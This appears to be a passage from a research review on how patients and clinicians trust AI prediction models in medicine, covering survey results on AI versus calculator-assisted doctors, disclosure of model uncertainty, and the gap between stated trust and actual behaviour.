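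The answers depended on how the researchers asked. Respondents trusted a doctor working alone most and a doctor using AI least. They were more likely to say they would follow a recommendation from a doctor using a calculator than from one using AI. But when they chose the kind of support they preferred, they most often chose a doctor using a calculator.

The medical condition affected their intentions far more than the source did. The table converts the published odds into percentages for the study's baseline respondent. It excludes undecided people and assumes that AI has the same effect in every scenario.

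| Recommendation | Doctor with calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a relative in intensive care for sepsis | 89% | 87% |
| Have a psychiatric evaluation for depression | 69% | 66% |

Some of the gap between the rows is unsurprising because sepsis is an emergency. Still, persuading patients to attend a psychiatric evaluation at all may be a bigger problem for a service than how they react to AI.

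Respondents may also have preferred calculators partly because they read, before answering, that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions and that AI cannot always do so. A model like the Danish one, which lists the answers behind each prediction, fits neither description well.

### Being told that the model was unsure

In the survey by Benda and colleagues, 95% of respondents said it was important to be told if AI had played a big role in their mental health diagnosis or treatment. Patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) were more divided. One compared AI to a plumber's tools, which the plumber doesn't need to explain. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

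Neither study examined whether patients would want to know that a model's prediction about them was uncertain. The closest evidence comes from other branches of medicine. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports discussions with patient and public advisory groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were so they could weigh their options. In a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, one member called it "ethically mandatory" to share everything known about a model with patients who ask. People who join advisory groups may want more information than most patients do.

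*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients* (2025) tested descriptions of a doctor's own uncertainty about a headache or a change in bowel habit. Participants tended to want the doctor to say more about the uncertainty, even though it could be more worrying, but some disagreed. How much the doctor disclosed made no significant difference to participants' trust in the doctor, their view of the doctor's competence or how likely they said they were to come back.

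If the same holds for a model's uncertainty, a clinician could be open with the woman at 48% without losing her trust. But hearing that a computer's prediction about her is uncertain may feel different from hearing that a doctor is still considering the possibilities. The reason for the uncertainty may matter more to her than the number. In the survey by Benda and colleagues, 58% were uncomfortable with a diagnosis from a program that was right 98% of the time but could not provide reasons for its diagnosis. The clinician could tell her that her thyroid condition might account for her symptoms and explain how they could find out.

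Before adopting such an explanation, a service could randomly assign referred patients to hear either the explanation or a simple invitation to an interview, then compare how many in each group attend. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment about diagnosing a rash, cautions that people may not act on the preferences they express online.

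### Stated trust and actual behaviour

What clinicians say about their trust in AI also doesn't reliably predict what they do. In the drug experiment, the wrong classification swayed even physicians who thought the AI was unreliable, and in the Vanderbilt trial, many clinicians who chose to assess suicide risk recorded no assessment.

Some surveys also use "trust" to mean something quite different from relying on a prediction. *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* (2026) reports higher trust among psychiatrists who had received AI training, but it measured trust by agreement that AI will become an important part of mental health care. That doesn't show whether a psychiatrist would follow a given prediction, including a wrong one.

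One of the Danish psychologists expected to spend a little longer on cases where the model was uncertain. Referral is meant to have this effect, but the hospital clinicians in the experiment on withheld predictions rated uncertain cases as only slightly harder than the others. The Danish service could test the psychologist's expectation by recording how long screeners spend on each application, how often they change their minds after seeing the model's output, and whether the clinical interview later supports their choice.
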